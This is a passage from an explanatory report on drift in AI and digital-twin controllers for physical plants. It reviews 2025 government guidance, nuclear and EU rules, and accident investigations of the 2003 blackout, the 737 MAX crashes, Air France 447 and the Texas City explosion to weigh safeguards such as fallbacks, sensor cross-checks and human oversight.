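The public record shows that learned controllers sometimes run real equipment safely for years, and that the equipment and sensors around them drift. It isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and the lack of published cases in which a drifted twin started a cascade is only weak evidence that such cascades are rare.

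### The guidance of December 2025

Government agencies have issued guidance without waiting for better records. On 3 December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The nine agencies come from seven countries, and CISA's partners include the Australian Signals Directorate and the British, Canadian, Dutch, German and New Zealand cybersecurity centres. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as those in power stations and waterworks.

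The guidance lists model drift among the main risks and describes it as a loss of accuracy when a model receives data that its training data did not represent. It adds that changes to a production process can affect performance. This description is close to covariate shift, so an owner who follows it and monitors only for unfamiliar data could miss a biased sensor.

Part of the agencies' guidance covers what to do when the AI performs badly. Owners should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety procedures. The agencies also want the operator, not the vendor, to control when AI features are on. They urge particular caution with AI that directly influences control, and advise owners to limit such control unless a person is involved in the decisions, because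 "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

Vendors should tell customers if they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or act inappropriately. This would help with the shortage of reported failures, although these notices might not become public.

### Which demands have evidence behind them

The warning about speed is well supported, mostly by evidence from other kinds of automation, such as the flight-planning failure in Britain. The demand to monitor for drift is also well founded, because the Trane trial recorded fouling, sensor drift and software changes within months.

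Evidence for the fallback is more indirect. Google, Trane and ENEOS all kept a conventional controller ready, and such a controller recovered from real faults in the pendulum and robot tests. Nobody has compared similar plants with and without one, and it would be hard to justify leaving it out for the sake of a comparison. The thresholds are a matter of judgement. CISA leaves owners to identify them, and the right values depend on how fast each plant can go wrong.

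Human involvement is the safeguard with the least evidence relative to how much the agencies rely on it. They expect people to supply context, catch errors and keep up their skills, but the experiments on operators showed that people don't reliably catch an automated system's errors. The agencies recognise part of this problem, warning that operators who rely on AI can miss critical information and lose the ability to run equipment by hand. At the ENEOS plant, the AI acts without approval for each move. If its record is as good as reported, the six months of review beforehand and the independent interlocks may have contributed more to safety than a person approving every valve movement would.

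The advice to keep refining models with new data needs the most care. Updating improved the simulated printer, the steel-forming robot and the drones, but a twin updated with data from a fouled jacket stops flagging the fouling. The agencies also ask owners to test models in simulation before putting them into service, but those tests will not catch this error if the simulator has been updated with the same data.

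### Nuclear regulators and the EU AI Act

Nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada published joint principles for AI in September 2024. Under these principles, the level of scrutiny depends on the consequences of a failure and how much autonomy the AI has. A twin that recommends a pump speed to an operator therefore needs less scrutiny than one that sets the speed itself. But people in the experiments often followed wrong advice, so the difference in scrutiny should probably be modest.

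Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to achieve robustness. If a system keeps learning in service, its developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. This rule is a good fit for a drifted twin that learns from the results of its own actions. It doesn't cover a policy that stays fixed while the plant changes, although the general duty of consistent performance would still apply.

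Many plant controllers may fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. For infrastructure, the high-risk category covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. AI that saves steam in a chemical plant with separate safety interlocks would probably not count under that heading. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

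## Accident reports: automation and people acting on a wrong picture

Accident investigators have to describe failures in detail, which company accounts rarely do. They collect recordings, interview witnesses and test equipment, so they can often trace an error from a measurement to a belief, then to an action and its consequences. Four well-documented cases are the North American blackout of 2003, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the loss of Air France Flight 447 and the Texas City refinery explosion. In each case, people or software acted on a false picture of a physical system, as a controller with a drifted twin would, although these systems used conventional models, sensors and automation rather than learned digital twins.

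### The 2003 blackout: a model that stopped running

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy operated the power lines. A regional coordinator, MISO, monitored the wider grid with two linked programs. The first, a state estimator that normally ran every five minutes, calculated voltages and power flows from live measurements and a record of which lines were in service. The second then simulated losing individual lines and power stations, one at a time, to check whether the rest would overload. Together the programs came close to the broad definition of a digital twin, because they tracked a particular grid, made predictions and informed operators' decisions.

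At 12:15 the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements because a line was out of service and nobody had yet set up the link that would have automatically updated its status in the model. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to investigate, corrected the line's status and had both programs working by 13:07. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the analyst then went to lunch, forgetting to turn the automatic runs back on.

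| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line trips in southern Ohio | MISO's model still has the line in service |
| 14:14 | – | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails soon afterwards, and its operators don't know |
| 14:40 | – | MISO restarts the automatic runs, but the model can't match the measurements |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy's Harding–Chamberlin line trips | Neither control room notices |
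| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips | MISO sees an overload and phones FirstEnergy four minutes later |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line trips | MISO's analysis works again |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips | The cascade spreads too fast for anyone to stop |

The three FirstEnergy lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 were all within their emergency ratings, and the first was carrying only 44% of its limit. Each touched a tree that had grown too tall, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

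MISO's residual check correctly showed at 12:15 that the model was wrong, but the check was still switched off after the repair. An alarm that sounded whenever the estimator missed two runs would have exposed the mistake within minutes. The estimator would then have run into the Stuart–Atlanta problem soon after 14:02 instead of at 14:40. MISO took about an hour to solve that problem, partly because an operator wrongly said that the line was in service. If that hour had started at 14:05, the model would have been working again at about the time FirstEnergy lost its first line.

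Even then, MISO would have had little time to spare. Grid rules gave operators up to 30 minutes to return the system to a safe state after a failure, and the second line tripped after 26 minutes. The model might also have failed a third time. MISO received signals from the switches at the ends of the Harding–Chamberlin line, but its software did not yet use them to register that the line was out.

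At FirstEnergy, by contrast, the computers were still collecting accurate data about the grid, but the program that turned the data into alarms had stalled. The software moved to a backup server with the alarm program still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that all its programs were running, but they didn't ask the operators whether the alarms had come back. Because there were no alarms, the operators assumed that nothing was wrong.

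FirstEnergy's operators also had independent information from their neighbours. At 14:32 AEP, the utility at the other end of the Star–South Canton line, phoned to say that the line had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy had no alarm for it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its equipment, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarm and so no problem. A minute later, AEP decided that its own reading, which was correct, was a "fluke". An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about strange voltages. At 15:56 FirstEnergy's staff still thought that the trouble was on AEP's system.

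Checking the state of the switches at 14:32 would have taken a few moments and shown that the alarms had missed something, half an hour before the first major FirstEnergy line failed. The investigators calculated that by 15:46 only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and that even this may have been too late. Such a cut would have been more than a fifth of the area's peak demand that year. A milder measure that AEP requested, a 350 MW cut in power transfers, would hardly have reduced the overload.

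The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force named four groups of causes for the blackout: poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming and inadequate diagnostic support from the regional coordinators. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blames the decisions, actions and inaction of people and organisations. Both management and software matter when designing a safeguard. Better management might have made the alarm software more reliable, but a warning that the alarms had failed would have helped under any management.

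### The 737 MAX: software that trusted one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted only when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and too high an angle makes the wing stall. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

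*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), reconstructs the first crash. On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read 21° too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Later tests showed that the standard installation check would have caught such an error, but KNKT couldn't establish whether the engineer had done the check properly.

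The next morning the aircraft left Jakarta. At one point the left sensor read 18° and the right one −3°. MCAS relied on the left sensor and pushed the nose down. The captain used an electric switch to bring the nose back up, but this also reset MCAS, so it could act again five seconds later. The captain's corrections kept the aircraft under control until the first officer took over. The captain had not explained how much correction the aircraft needed, and the first officer applied too little. Each time MCAS acted, the stabiliser moved further out of position, until a pull of more than 100 pounds (about 450 newtons) on the controls could not hold the nose up and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

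Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the fault before the aircraft left the ground, because the recorder logged the 21° gap during the take-off run. MCAS could have stopped acting until the readings agreed, without identifying which sensor was wrong. Boeing had intended the aircraft to display a warning when the sensors disagreed but had not enabled it correctly. KNKT concluded that the missing warning made the fault harder for pilots and engineers to diagnose.

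Boeing accepted a single sensor because its safety assessment rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", one level below "hazardous". That rating did not require the detailed analysis that might have exposed the weakness. In choosing it, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Boeing tested the failure in a simulator at high speed, where MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6°, but not at low speed, where a later design change let it move the stabiliser by 2.5°. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. The assessment was in effect a model of the aircraft and its pilots, and like an outdated digital twin, it no longer matched the system in service.

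### The crew who switched the trim off

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the evening before, and landed safely. When the warnings began, the captain held the nose angle and engine thrust steady and gave control to the first officer. The captain then compared both pilots' displays with a standby instrument and confirmed that the captain's display was wrong. An off-duty pilot sitting behind them noticed when the aircraft began to dive. After 12 activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain saw that the stabiliser was moving by itself and switched off its electric motor. A few minutes later the captain switched the motor back on, then off again when the fault returned. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

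The first crew successfully switched to a simpler fallback, but this doesn't prove that they were more careful than the second. The captain knew that an engineer had just replaced the sensor. The off-duty pilot was also free to watch the flight, unlike the second person in Skitka's laboratory experiment, who had other work to do.

The crew then carried on to Jakarta, although a stall warning shook the captain's control column for about 96 minutes. KNKT calls that decision highly unusual. After landing, the captain recorded three warnings in the maintenance log but left out the stall warning and the use of the cut-out switches, which were back in their normal position. The aircraft therefore returned to full automation with the fault uncorrected. The captain also sent a report to the airline's safety department, which acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.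 A fallback that protects one crew can hide the danger from the next, so it needs to leave a record and keep the automation off until someone has found the cause.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off. Its left sensor read as much as 74.5° when the right one read 15.3°. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. A correct installation test would not have prevented this fault, but comparing the two sensors would have caught both this fault and the Lion Air one. This crew also switched off the stabiliser motor, but found that adjusting the stabiliser by hand did not work, according to early findings summarised by KNKT. The same fallback had worked for the first Lion Air crew, but that one success did not show that it would work in all the conditions where pilots might need it.

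Investigators disagreed about how much the crews contributed. KNKT listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air without ranking them. The list began with Boeing's assumptions about pilots and its reliance on one sensor, and included the incomplete log and the accident crew's handling of the emergency. According to the flight-tracking company Flightradar24, French investigators believed that the crew's inadequate actions before MCAS first activated had played a role in the Ethiopian crash. The NTSB objected to the Ethiopian investigators' finding about missing documentation because Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators four months before the Ethiopian crash.

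### Air France 447: automation that did withdraw

On Air France Flight 447, the automation worked as designed and stopped relying on bad sensor data, as MCAS should have. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The speed on one display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the flight control system rejected the data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changed to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

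The captain was resting, so the two co-pilots had to take over an aircraft at cruising altitude without warning. Within about ten seconds, one of them correctly said that they had lost the speeds. But the pilot at the controls kept raising the nose, to more than 10°, and the crew lost control. France's accident investigator, the BEA, traced the crash to a succession of events that began with the inconsistent speeds and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

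A faster residual check would not have helped here, because the system and the pilots both detected the bad readings almost at once. Another probe of the same kind might have iced up too. An independent source, such as motion sensors, could have given a rough ground speed, but wind would have made it a less accurate measure of airspeed.

The fallback was the weakest part of the system. An aircraft in steady flight keeps roughly the same speed if nobody changes its nose angle or thrust, and neither of those measurements depends on the pitot probes. The captain of the first Lion Air flight held both steady when the warnings began. On Flight 447, the same response would probably have given the crew time to think. Automation could in principle provide a similar pause by holding the aircraft steady for a minute before handing over control.

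The case shows a risk in AI controllers that hand control to people when the controllers are uncertain. Even when a controller correctly rejects its data, the handover can cause an accident by giving a surprised operator a harder task than the controller had. Human operators, like the fallback for the unstable reactor, can recover a system only within limits, which depend on how much warning and practice the operators have had.

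### Texas City: a level that seemed to fall

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that included a tall tower for separating hydrocarbons. At 3:05 a.m. an alarm correctly warned of a high liquid level in the tower, but other alarms that should have sounded did not. From 7:30 a.m. until the explosion at 1:20 p.m., the level indicator falsely showed the liquid falling towards normal, according to EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005).

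The operators kept filling and heating the tower. Their supervisor left for a family emergency without naming a replacement, so one operator had to manage the restart while also watching other units. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), shortly before noon the liquid was 30 m deep, about 15 times its normal level, while the instrument showed 2.64 m and falling. The liquid eventually overfilled the tower and a drum connected to it, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured.

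A mass balance could have shown that the level indicator was wrong. More liquid was entering the tower than leaving it, so the level was rising, but the indicator showed it falling. The indicator was wrong by more than 27 m, an error that even flow meters too crude to detect slow drift could have revealed over several hours. A separate high-level trip that stopped the feed would have worked even if nobody had done the calculation.

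A digital twin might not have helped. If its estimator had relied mostly on the level sensor, the twin would have shown a falling level too. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the tower had a history of abnormal start-ups with high levels and pressures. A model trained on records of those start-ups could have learned to treat a high level as normal, much as a twin can with a fouled jacket.

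The easiest time to pause was before the unit started. The CSB concluded that workers should not have started the tower, because its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve were already faulty. A rule against starting a unit whose protective instruments don't work would have been enough, without anyone having to detect drift. But the CSB also found cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest at the refinery, all of which make such a rule harder to follow.

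The deaths also depended on where the refinery had put its trailers, which was unrelated to the false reading. All the people who died were in or near trailers, some only 121 feet (37 m) from the release. If the trailers had been further away, the same errors could have destroyed equipment without killing anyone.

### What accident reports can and cannot show

A single well-documented accident can prove that a mechanism is possible, even if it is not obvious from a diagram of the system. The blackout shows that people repairing a model can switch off the check that found the error, and the Lion Air flights show that a working fallback can leave a fault in place for the next crew.

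Claims that a safeguard would have prevented an accident are less certain, and some have more evidence than others. For the blackout, engineers spent thousands of hours matching a simulation to measurements from more than 1,500 places on the grid, then used it to test different responses. But nobody has tested whether a timer on MISO's estimator would have changed the outcome. Warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The call at 14:32 stands out now, but FirstEnergy's operators had been dealing with low voltages and making routine calls all afternoon.

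Accident reports are a poor source for failure rates. KNKT estimated that about 250 of the new aircraft had flown a total of 500,000 hours, or a million hours of sensor operation, since each has two sensors. One failure gives a rate of one per million hours, ten times the limit for a hazardous failure. But a single failure is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one in 40 million hours to one in 180,000, so it can't show whether the sensor met the limit. Boeing's longer record for the 737 contains 25 false stall warnings, mostly from faults in these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or fewer than one per 19 million hours of sensor operation. Working backwards from an accident is likely to overestimate how often its cause occurs. The branching models of cascades have a similar problem, because they require records of the failures that stopped early as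 well as those that spread.

Successful pauses seldom lead to a full investigation, so a collection of accident reports would make people seem worse at stopping than they are. KNKT's report contains a rare count of what 737 crews did when the stall warning came on, covering 27 cases between 2001 and 2018. Eighteen crews turned back, three diverted to another airport, five continued, and one crew's response isn't recorded. At least 21 of the 27 therefore cut their flights short. Most of these crews appear in the report only as numbers in a table. The first Lion Air crew's flight received a detailed analysis because the aircraft crashed the next morning, although KNKT says that Indonesian rules required an investigation of that flight anyway.

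Drift in an AI controller may be hard to recognise after an accident. KNKT could identify the false reading because the flight recorder had stored data from both sensors. To blame a drifted model, investigators would need to know which version was running, what it predicted and how the plant then behaved. If the controller records only its actions, investigators may attribute the accident to a faulty sensor, worn equipment or operator error. The involvement of an autonomous machine doesn't establish drift either. The driverless truck that hit an excavator in Australia moved because its communication link had returned, and nothing in that account suggests an outdated model. A count of accidents officially blamed on drifted AI controllers could therefore be too low, and will remain hard to interpret until plants routinely store their models' predictions alongside the measurements.
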